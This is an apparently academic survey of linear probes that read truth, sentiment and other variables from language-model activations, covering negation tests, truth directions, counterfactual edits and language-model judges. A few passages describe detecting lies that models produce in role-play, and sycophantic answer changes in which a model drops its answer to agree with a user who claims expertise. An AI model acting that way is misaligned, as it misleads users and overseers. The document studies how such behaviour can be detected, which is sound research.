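The accuracies below 50% are the most informative results in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment. The two researchers list several variables that the probes might have found, including "true and contains no negation". A probe that tracked this variable would give every negated sentence the same low score, so its accuracy would be about 50%, not 37%. Association and text probability fit the 37% result better, because their correlation with truth reverses on negated sentences.

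A score near chance has many possible explanations. The model may not know the facts, negation may push the activations somewhere the probe's output is mostly noise, the truth of negated sentences may lie along a different direction, or the effects of two variables on the score may cancel out. An AUROC near 0 rules out most of these explanations, because it means the probe ranks nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Its score therefore carries almost complete information about truth, and reversing the sign would make it an excellent classifier for negated sentences. By contrast, a score unrelated to truth would almost always have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58 on a balanced test set of 478 statements.

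Suppose a probe's score is a weighted sum of truth and truth × polarity, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two weights add on affirmative sentences, but on negated ones the second is subtracted from the first, so they can cancel.

| Weight on truth | Weight on truth × polarity | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
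| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The score of a probe with an AUROC of exactly 0.50 may therefore depend a good deal on truth, and the score of one with an AUROC of 0.08 may still depend on it somewhat. An AUROC near 0 shows that the score is dominated by a variable whose correlation with truth reverses in the test set, but it doesn't identify that variable.

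Accuracy is harder to interpret than AUROC because it also depends on the probe's threshold. If the word "not" raised every score by the same large amount, the probe would label everything true and be right half the time, even if it ranked the sentences perfectly. Such a shift can lower accuracy to 50% but no further, so Levinstein and Herrmann's lowest figures suggest that the ranking was partly inverted.

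### Separating truth from probable text

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their datasets to separate truth from text probability. They worked with the LLaMA-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their statements follow templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and both of these sets have a negated version. They chose the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" were not mostly true. (This removes one word-level shortcut, but a truth probe should still have to beat a classifier that sees only short word sequences.)

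The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it was 0.85 for the statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for their negations. The sign reverses because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the statement false.

They also built a set with no factual statements, made up of 10,000 pieces of text written by LLaMA-13B, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one. A probe trained on this set can learn about probability but not about truth. It was accurate on the Spanish translations, so what it learned carries over to factual sentences, but it performed worse than chance on sets where probability and truth are negatively correlated.

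Adding negated cities to the cities training data improved the probes' accuracy, mostly on negated Spanish translations, a topic they had not seen. These probes clearly weren't using text probability, which would have given the opposite answers.

The result for number comparisons is also good evidence against association. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the two bigger models, these probes labelled the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. Sixty-one and seventy-four have no special association, so a probe could hardly have learned to use association from these sentences. It could still have learned text probability, if the models assign higher probability to true comparisons than to false ones.

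### Shifting activations along the truth direction

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions. To find out where to intervene, they took a prompt ending in a false statement about Chicago and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a prompt that named Toronto instead, which made the statement true. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model answered TRUE or FALSE.

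At these positions, they added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled the shift so that the probe would give the average false statement, once shifted, the same score as the average true one. An effect of 0 means that the model's answers did not change, and 1 means that it called false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse.

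They compared two main ways to find the direction. The *mass-mean* direction is the difference between the class averages, as in Li and Kim's grammaticality probes. Logistic regression finds the weights that classify best, which can tilt away from the truth direction to cancel interference from other features. Each cell below gives the effect of making false statements look true, then the effect of making true statements look false.

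| Training data | 13B, mass-mean | 13B, logistic | 70B, mass-mean | 70B, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| Larger than | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 1.01 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 1.03 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
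| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.46 |

Many of these effects are large, so the directions influence the models' answers. But the experiment can't show that they do this by changing the represented truth value, because the shifted statements were all affirmative Spanish translations, where truth and text probability correlate at 0.95. The mass-mean direction for probable text also had substantial effects, although the probe was trained without labelled facts. Marks and Tegmark call it a surprisingly good baseline and suggest that this correlation may explain why.

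Running the same intervention on negated translations would be much more informative, because a shift towards "true" should still make the model answer TRUE more often, while a shift towards "probable" or "closely associated" should make it answer FALSE more often.

The table also shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to its direction's causal effect. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more accurate on the Spanish translations than those trained on "larger than" alone, but their directions had much weaker effects in the 13B model.

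### One general direction and one that depends on polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failures on negated sentences with two directions. The *general truth direction*, t_G, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The *polarity-dependent direction*, t_P, separates them one way for affirmative sentences and the opposite way for negated ones. They model a statement's activations as

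activation = average for its dataset + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated.

True and false affirmative statements then differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the angle between these two differences depends only on the lengths of t_G and t_P. When t_P is longer, the differences point in roughly opposite directions, and a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative sentences will be inverted on negated ones. When the lengths are equal, the differences are perpendicular and the probe is at chance on negated sentences. When t_G is longer, the probe transfers.

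Marks and Tegmark had already found that, in LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, then at right angles to it, and finally the same. They suggested that the early layers represent something like close association and the later ones a more abstract variable. If so, t_P may not involve truth at all, since the four sentences about Paris can't distinguish association from truth × polarity.

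*Truth is Universal* reports the same two-dimensional structure in models from the LLaMA and Gemma families. A classifier built on the two directions correctly classified 94% of simple statements. It also detected 95% of lies that the model itself produced in role-play scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. *Social Priors* (2026) applied the same estimation method to Qwen3-32B and found that t_G had an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and within negated ones. Calculating the two separately is good practice because a pooled figure can hide a failure in the smaller group.

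A direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements might still depend on something else. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a commenter asked whether t_G might be a mixture that includes, for example, truth multiplied by whether the text is in French. In English text, that variable matches truth except possibly for its sign, and its correlation with truth would reverse in French text. Bürger replied that they could not rule this out, since nobody can test every possible shift, but that t_G still worked on new topics, new types of statement and the role-play scenarios.

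### How the two directions change with depth

The studies so far mostly examined one layer or a few. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 on, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, while those from the middle layers transferred well.

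A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences would have seen no difference between layer 5 and layer 20. The inversion also shows that the early layers contain the relevant facts, because a model with no information about where Paris is could not produce an AUROC of 0.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much truth-related variance in the activations each of Bürger's directions explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. If the two directions are perpendicular and their squared lengths are proportional to these shares, the angle between the affirmative and negated differences is about 126 degrees at layer 7 and 90 degrees at layer 12. These angles fit the observed change from inversion to transfer.

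Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing and not a universal property of truth representations. This conclusion is convincing for the model they analysed in detail. Even at the transition, the two directions leave about half of the truth-related variance unexplained at layer 7 and about a third at layer 12.

### Arithmetic, counting and instructions

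Negation requires little work from a model beyond looking up a fact. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require several steps. Probes trained on city facts transferred to conjunctions ("Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany"), but at layer 25 they did much worse on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On these five-city statements, a probe trained on the same kind of statement had an AUROC of about 0.82, while one trained on two-city statements, which a model can solve without counting, scored only 0.57. The drop began with lists of three cities.

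Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", did well on new equations of that kind but much worse on equations with two or three operations. Probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Probes trained on one-operation equations transferred surprisingly well to city facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25, which is hard to explain by word association.

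Where the transferred probe fails, it scores near chance rather than well below it, which makes the failures hard to interpret. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' own answers. Where even a probe trained on the task does poorly, the model may not have worked out whether the statement is true. For five-city lists, the probe trained on the task scored 0.82, so some information was available that the transferred probe missed. It is unclear whether the transferred probe was reading a different variable or the right one along a different direction. Harder statements were also longer in these data.

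Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became nearly perpendicular to those found without the instruction. In some layers, probes trained without the instruction performed much worse on prompts that included it. But the instruction improved transfer from two-operation equations to city facts, where probes reached an average AUROC of 0.96.

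These changes may depend less on the instruction than on the position the probe reads from. When the prompt included the question but not "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the original ones. After "Answer:", the model is about to output its answer, so the probe may be reading the upcoming word instead of a stored judgement about the statement. A nonsense phrase of the same length, followed by "Answer:", also changed the directions, but by less, and did not improve transfer as much. The full effect therefore seems to require both the question and the answer cue.

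Text before the statement also affects truth probes. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the probes respond to relevant premises, as they should, but often also to irrelevant context. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end in a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

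### Is the general direction really general?

The case for a general truth direction rests partly on differences between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on their negations in eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in the two Llama-2-7B models. They succeeded on four topics in the 13B and 8B models, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, simple and complex probes did about equally well. Bao and colleagues infer that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported were due to the language model, not the probes, and that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models.

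Their criterion for success was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. They also used only one layer per model, chosen for how well it separates true from false statements overall. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions evenly matched in the instruction-tuned version. The same model might have passed on more topics a few layers later. But Levinstein and Herrmann had used the last layers of their model, where a general direction should have been easiest to find, and their probes still failed. This supports the view that the model matters, although the unbalanced training data and ambiguous statements in that experiment could also explain the failure.

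Bao and colleagues ran a control on a network with randomly initialised weights. Probes on this network had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained network. The information the probes used evidently came from training, whereas even a random network preserves simple input variables. But a network also learns associations from its training text, so this result is not evidence that the probes detect truth rather than association.

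The same limitation applies to several of their other transfer results. Probes trained on simple statements worked on conjunctions, disjunctions and question answering. Using one to filter a model's answers to trivia questions raised accuracy from 55% to 64% while keeping 80% of the answers. Correct answers to trivia questions are usually probable and closely associated with the question, so these tests contain few conflict cases. Keeping the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability might work just as well.

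Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, provide evidence on both sides. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe transferred well to the other four types, but the probes did little better than chance (AUROCs of about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In one, the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie.

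Probes trained on the dishonest-person data, where the labels are reversed, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth, which is equivalent to 0.72 for literal truth with the sign flipped. The probes had therefore partly learned to detect literally false statements, which the near-chance results in the opposite direction would not have shown.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a single direction can separate the classes in every dataset. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general directions exist alongside narrower ones. But as they point out, a linear probe can also add up several narrower directions, each of which separates the classes in one domain, and the sum will look general on every dataset used to train the probe. In an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shifting activations along most of the narrower directions raised the probability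 of correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while shifting them along the general direction lowered it. The effects were small, and the test questions were all factual, which favours directions learned from factual data.

Their analysis also explains why angles between probes can mislead. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions accounted for 56% of the variation in how well one probe transferred to the other's data, while a cosine weighted toward the directions in which activations vary more accounted for 98%. Two probes can be nearly perpendicular and still rank the same statements in almost the same order, so the perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found under different prompts are weaker evidence than the drops in transfer. The same caution applies to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which used ordinary cosines to show that the directions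 for "is true" and "is false" are not exact opposites in 16 models.

### Truth and common belief

Tests with negation, nonfactual text and number comparisons make text probability and association poor explanations for the best truth probes, at least in the middle layers of larger models. But they don't separate truth from common belief. Nearly everyone with an opinion believes that Paris is in France and not in Japan, so the true statements are the widely accepted ones in all four cells. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this, as do Bao and colleagues.

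Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem is hard to avoid because researchers can only label statements that people largely agree on. Mistakes in the labels make it worse. One of the datasets labels the statement that humans have five senses as true. This is a common belief but at best debatable, so the label would raise the score of a probe that tracked common belief.

Popular misconceptions that specialists have refuted provide conflict cases. A fair test would use only questions that the model answers correctly when asked directly, since otherwise it may have no representation of the right answer for a probe to find. This excludes the misconceptions that the model has absorbed from its training text, which are the cases where a detector of false statements would be most useful.

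## Edits that change one variable in a text

Crossed sets compare separate texts, which still differ in ways that nobody labelled. Editing a text avoids most of these differences. Inserting "not" is an unusually easy edit, because one word flips whether the sentence is true, but most variables can't be changed with one word. For example, to turn a complaint about the food into praise without changing what the reviewer says about the service, someone has to rewrite part of the review, and someone has to check the result.

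### Who writes the second version

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some workers changed "3 stars" to "8 stars", and others put sarcastic quotation marks around praise. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%. A recurrent neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones. When they trained it on both, these figures rose to 81.7% and 92.0%, because a review's genre no longer predicted its sentiment.

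When two workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter, so a text has many acceptable counterfactual versions. A network trained only on revised reviews reached 62.5% accuracy on the originals, against 89.1% on revised ones. Revised reviews evidently have patterns of their own, so a drop in accuracy on edited texts doesn't always mean that the network relied on a nuisance variable.

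In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that a dataset's creators, as experts on it, make small changes to its test items, usually ones that alter the correct answer. They made such changes themselves for ten existing datasets. About a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 items. On their strictest measure, contrast consistency, a model passes only if it answers every version of an item correctly. They advise against automatic rules, because a rule that reliably changes the right answer would usually have to solve the task first. They also note that these sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that a failure shows the model's decision rule is wrong near that item, but a success can't show that the rule is right.

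Most of these edits flip the target. Measuring how much a probe depends on a nuisance also requires edits that flip the nuisance and leave the target unchanged. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) provides both kinds for restaurant reviews. Crowd workers edited the description of the food, service, ambiance or noise in 2,299 reviews, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five workers then labelled each text, and in 99% of the edits the majority label for the edited aspect matched the one the editor intended.

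Editing text by rule takes less work than editing it by hand. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) swapped words that name identity groups and averaged the absolute change in a classifier's score. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

Language models now write many of the edits. In 2021, Feder, Oved and colleagues (*CausaLM*) considered it intractable in most cases to generate a text that differs in only one concept, so they altered the model's representation of the text instead. Generating edits is now easy, but the edits can also change other variables. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2024) studied reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's responses. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had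 GPT-4o rewrite each review to change whether it began with one. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. The reward model penalizes typos, so comparing the originals with the rewrites wrongly suggested that it penalized initial vowels.

One remedy is to rewrite the text twice. The first rewrite changes the variable, and the second restores its original value. Comparing the two rewrites with each other removes the spurious effect of fixing typos, because neither contains any. The method is provably unbiased if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the edit and add to the score independently of everything else.

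Keeping an edit minimal seems harder than giving it the intended effect. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), human annotators checked edits meant to introduce faults into research papers and found that 90.2% damaged the paper's soundness as intended, but only 79.4% were minimal. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a stricter division of labour, in which one model writes the edit, a model from another family verifies it, and people decide which way a correct score should move.

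### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the ideal behind these tests a formal definition. Let X(n) be the text as it would have been if the nuisance had the value n and nothing else had changed. A score f is *counterfactually invariant* to the nuisance if

f(X(n)) = f(X(n′)) for all values n and n′.

Nobody observes both versions of a natural text, so Veitch and colleagues derived a condition for invariance that can be tested on ordinary data. If the label causes the text, as a reviewer's opinion causes the review, an invariant score must be statistically independent of the nuisance among texts with the same label. A crossed set can be used to check this by holding the target fixed. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because it concerns distributions of scores rather than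 individual texts. If changing the nuisance raised the score of half the reviews and lowered that of the other half, the distribution of scores could still be the same for both values of the nuisance.

The condition also changes when the text causes the label, as when readers vote a review "helpful" after reading it. If a common cause such as the type of product links sentiment to helpfulness, an invariant score is independent of sentiment overall, but generally not among reviews with the same label. Comparing reviews with the same label would then make the score appear to depend on sentiment, even though editing the sentiment doesn't change it. Edits avoid this problem, so they are worth making even when a crossed set is available.

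### Four pairs of variables

Klein used edits to compare many probes for the same target. The four main settings draw on CEBaB, BiasBios (a collection of online biographies labelled with occupation and gender) and short Amazon reviews.

| Setting | Target | Nuisance | Editor | Nuisance edits | Accepted by both judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | Sentiment about service | Sentiment about food | Crowd workers | 210 | 41% |
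| BiasBios | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | Language model | 1,561 | 93% |
| Amazon, negation | Negative sentiment | Words such as "not" and "never" | Language model | 1,427 | 58% |
| Amazon, first person | Negative sentiment | Words such as "I" and "my" | Language model | 1,083 | 68% |

The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote the edits in the last three settings. For the biographies, it swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and the first name. For the Amazon reviews, it proposed replacements such as "fails" for "doesn't work". A program inserted them by exact match, which kept the rest of the review unchanged and prevented the problem with the typos.

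Two language models judged every pair without being told which text had been edited or which variable should differ. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the target was the same, the nuisance had changed, the text was still fluent and nothing else important was different. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used a word list to check the nuisance, and the judges also had to find the opinion equally strong in both texts. One judge was gpt-oss-120b, so in three settings it judged its own edits. The other judge, from the Qwen family, was usually stricter.

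Klein also made *placebo edits*, which replace neutral words with synonyms and change neither variable. They show how much rewording alone changes a score. Without them, one can't tell whether a small change after a nuisance edit comes from the nuisance variable or from the rewording.

The probes used activations from seven layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, averaged over the words of the text. Klein trained ten ordinary probes at each layer: a difference of class means, five logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights, and four partial-least-squares probes, which combine a few directions that vary strongly with the label. This gave 70 probes per model and setting. The target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts.

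### The measures

Let s(x) be the score of a text, x′ the edited text, and Δ the class gap, measured on a crossed set. Klein computes four quantities besides ordinary AUROC:

- Nuisance sensitivity = average of ±[s(x′) − s(x)] / Δ, over edits that flip only N. The sign makes the result positive when the score moves towards the class that usually accompanied the new value of N in training.
- Target sensitivity = the same average over edits that flip only T, signed towards the new class. Only CEBaB has such edits.
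- Leakage = ½ Σₜ |AUROC of s for N among texts with T = t, minus 0.5|. It ranges from 0 to 0.5.
- Conflict score = AUROC of s for T among texts in which T and N differ.

The score T + 0.5N, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, has a target sensitivity of 1, a nuisance sensitivity of 0.5, a leakage of 0.26 and a conflict score of 0.76. Less noise would raise both the leakage and the conflict score without changing the nuisance's share of the score, so only the two sensitivities measure the mixture itself.

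### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

Klein counted two probes as equivalent if a 90% confidence interval for the difference in their AUROCs lay within ±0.01. For training data with 90% agreement, the table shows the nuisance sensitivity of all ordinary probes equivalent to the best one.

| Setting | Best AUROC, Qwen / Gemma | Equivalent probes, Qwen / Gemma | Nuisance sensitivity, Qwen | Nuisance sensitivity, Gemma |
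|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.966 / 0.979 | 9 / 8 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| BiasBios | 0.998 / 0.998 | 65 / 61 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.992 / 0.994 | 45 / 60 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon, first person | 0.993 / 0.994 | 27 / 49 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Rewriting what a review says about the food moves the "service" score of the worst of the equivalent CEBaB probes 83% of the way to the other class. Depending on which of the 65 equivalent BiasBios probes one picks, the score may barely respond to gender or may move by two fifths of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Placebo edits typically move the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06.

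Choosing the most accurate probe does not reliably select one that is insensitive to the nuisance variable. Across the competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for Gemma on CEBaB to +0.38 for Gemma on BiasBios. Target sensitivity doesn't identify such probes either. All the near-best CEBaB probes responded about as strongly as they should to edits about the service (0.84 to 1.19), but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. Mixed scores would produce this pattern, since they respond fully to the target whatever else they contain.

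The conflict score catches some of these failures. On conflict cases, Qwen's near-best probes scored 0.44 to 0.69 on CEBaB. They scored 0.83 to 0.97 on BiasBios, even though gender edits changed some of these probes' outputs a lot. The BiasBios scores are high because surgeons and nurses are so easy to tell apart that the probes still mostly rank them correctly.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, made a similar case for image probes without using edits. For a concept such as horses, they trained a probe and collected horse-free images that it wrongly labelled as horses. They then trained a second probe to separate these from other horse-free images. Across 148 concepts, the second probes detected the original concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first probes. This is weaker evidence than an edit would give. The first probe's scores selected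 the second probe's examples, so the second would partly recover the first one's direction even if that direction tracked only horses and noise.

### Two sources of sensitivity

The correlation in a probe's training data is the obvious source of its nuisance sensitivity. When target and nuisance agreed in 50% of the training texts, the near-best probes on BiasBios and both Amazon settings had nuisance sensitivities within 0.08 of zero. But on CEBaB, the sensitivities of Qwen's near-best probes still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28.

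The second source is the geometry of the activations. The direction in which activations change with praise for the service may overlap with the direction for food, perhaps because both involve praise. Klein found cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between the two directions on CEBaB. When the directions overlap, a probe along one also picks up part of the other, even if its training data are perfectly crossed.

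Klein separated the two sources in a simulation with artificial activations

x = T·u + N·v + noise,

where u and v are directions of length 1 in a 256-dimensional space. A nuisance edit simply adds or subtracts v, so it can't go wrong. For a difference-of-means probe, one can work out the expected result by hand. Let k be the cosine between u and v, and let c = 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the share of training texts in which T and N agree. The positive class then contains N more often than the negative class by c, so the probe's direction is u + c·v. The edit moves the score by (u + c·v)·v = k + c, and the class gap on a crossed set is (u + c·v)·u = 1 + kc. Therefore

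nuisance sensitivity = (k + c) / (1 + kc).

With no overlap and 90% agreement, this gives 0.8, close to the roughly 0.75 for ordinary probes in the simulation. With crossed training data (c = 0), the sensitivity equals the overlap k. In the simulation, it rose by more than 0.8 as the overlap grew, while AUROC changed by at most 0.03.

A crossed training set therefore doesn't guarantee a probe that ignores the nuisance variable. Logistic regression can do better than a difference of means because it can adjust its direction to cancel the nuisance variable's effect. It didn't do this in the simulation, which had a lot of noise, but it mostly did on CEBaB. In one CEBaB training sample, the logistic probe with the best development accuracy had a nuisance sensitivity of 0.13 for Qwen and 0.00 for Gemma.

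### Choosing or repairing a probe

Counterfactual edits take a lot of work to make, so it would be useful to find the less sensitive probes without them. Klein tried choosing the probe with the highest conflict score on development data, which requires nuisance labels but no edits. A second version added *erased* probes to the candidates. To train these, Klein estimated the difference in mean activation between N = 1 and N = 0 within each target class, removed the directions of these differences from the activations, and then fitted a logistic regression. The table gives the chosen probe's nuisance sensitivity on test data, at 90% agreement, for Qwen and then Gemma.

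| Setting | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict score | Highest conflict score, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| BiasBios | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Amazon, first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

Average AUROC fell only slightly, by at most 0.012 with the ordinary probes and 0.007 with the erased ones. These figures overstate how much worse the probes became, because the test data had the same correlation as the training data, so using the nuisance could raise a probe's score.

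This works even though the score "minus N" ranks conflict cases perfectly, because Klein chose among probes trained to predict the target from data in which the nuisance agreed with it. Such training is very unlikely to produce "minus N". Choosing the probe with the least leakage, among those within 0.01 of the best AUROC, was less reliable and gave slightly worse results for negation.

Erasure is the more effective of the two remedies, but it is incomplete where the directions overlap most. On CEBaB, even with the best choice, Qwen's service score still moved by a third of the class gap when only the food changed. Both methods also require someone to identify the nuisance variable and label it first.

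### Edits that change more or less than they should

All of these numbers assume that the edits work as intended, but negation edits can also change the target variable. Replacing "not good" with "bad", for example, removes a negation but also makes the opinion harsher. With crossed training data, removing a negation shifted Klein's scores by about 0.06 to 0.07 towards negative sentiment, the opposite of what reliance on negation words would produce. Adding a negation can make the opinion milder, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary". In a sample of accepted edits, two further language models rated 12–22% of the negation edits as wrong, and 24–28% of those that added a negation.

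This fault hides some of the effect that the edits are supposed to measure. Probes probably absorb negation almost as readily as first-person wording, although the raw figures suggest a large difference. With 90% agreement, competitive probes had a median sensitivity of 0.05–0.06 to negation and 0.12–0.17 to first-person wording. The increases over crossed training data, which remove the constant error, were 0.09–0.11 for negation and 0.11–0.16 for first-person wording. Rewriting twice would not have solved the problem, because the side effect depends on the direction of the edit, which violates the first assumption of Reber and colleagues.

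Identity swaps fail in a different way, because changing the group can also change a comment's toxicity or meaning. Garg and colleagues noted that "That's so gay" is an insult in many forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a good toxicity classifier should score them differently. They called such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and mostly avoided them by testing on non-toxic comments. Klein ran a fifth setting with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. The two judges accepted only 13% of the swaps that replaced these groups with Christians or straight people, and 29% of the swaps from "Christian" to "Muslim". Replacing "gay" with "straight" in a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple changes the claim as well as the group. In the swaps to Christians or straight people, the Qwen judge marked a change in toxicity about half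 the time, while gpt-oss-120b marked no change in toxicity but often a major change in meaning. Klein sensibly left this setting out of the main results.

An edit can also change too little. Feder and colleagues point out that after a politician's name is deleted from an article, a classifier could probably still identify the politician. If a score doesn't change after such an edit, the rest of the text may still contain information about the nuisance variable.

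Averaging signed changes can mislead even when every edit is perfect. If half the edits raise the score by 0.3 and the rest lower it by 0.2, the signed average is 0.05, although a typical edit moves the score by 0.25. Something similar happened on CEBaB, where Qwen's median signed sensitivity with crossed training data was 0.07 but its median absolute sensitivity was 0.25. Placebo edits gave 0.06, so the probes seem to respond to food, but unsystematically. The comparison with placebo edits is not quite fair, because crowd workers often rewrote a large part of a review, whereas a placebo edit swaps a few words. CEBaB's own edits about ambiance or noise would be closer in size to the food edits, though they also carry sentiment.

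### Which edits survive the judges

Klein tested the judges by planting errors in edits they had already accepted. Reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled text got past both judges in at most 10% of cases. Changes in the strength of an opinion got past both in up to 18%, and past gpt-oss-120b alone in 58–68%. The check on strength, which matters most for negation, therefore depends mainly on the other judge.

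CEBaB's human labels allow a second check. On a sample with extra failed edits, the two judges together rejected 84% of the failures, and 94% of the pairs they accepted were correct. They also rejected half of the edits that were correct by the human labels, so the accepted edits may not be typical. Across Qwen's near-best probes, nuisance sensitivity ranged from 0.61 to 1.15 on all 210 food edits and from 0.46 to 0.89 on the 86 accepted ones. The judges may have rejected bad edits that exaggerated the effect, or good edits to which the probes were especially sensitive.

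A language model used to check edits may wrongly reject those that other models also find hard. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) had language models check pairs of sentences in which one should be more acceptable than the other. They compared pairs whose label most human judges supported. Ten other language models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that the main model-based filter flagged than on those it accepted. The flagged pairs were harder in all 70 combinations of filter and tested model. The judges and tested models evidently share some weaknesses, so the filter tends to remove items that the tested models get wrong. Judging grammatical acceptability is different from checking an edit, but the same effect could make probes look less sensitive than they are.

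The ranking of probes is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Klein recomputed the ranking with all edits, with the edits that either judge accepted, and with the edits that each judge accepted alone. The rank correlation with the main results was at least 0.87 in every setting.

### Why BiasBios is an easy case

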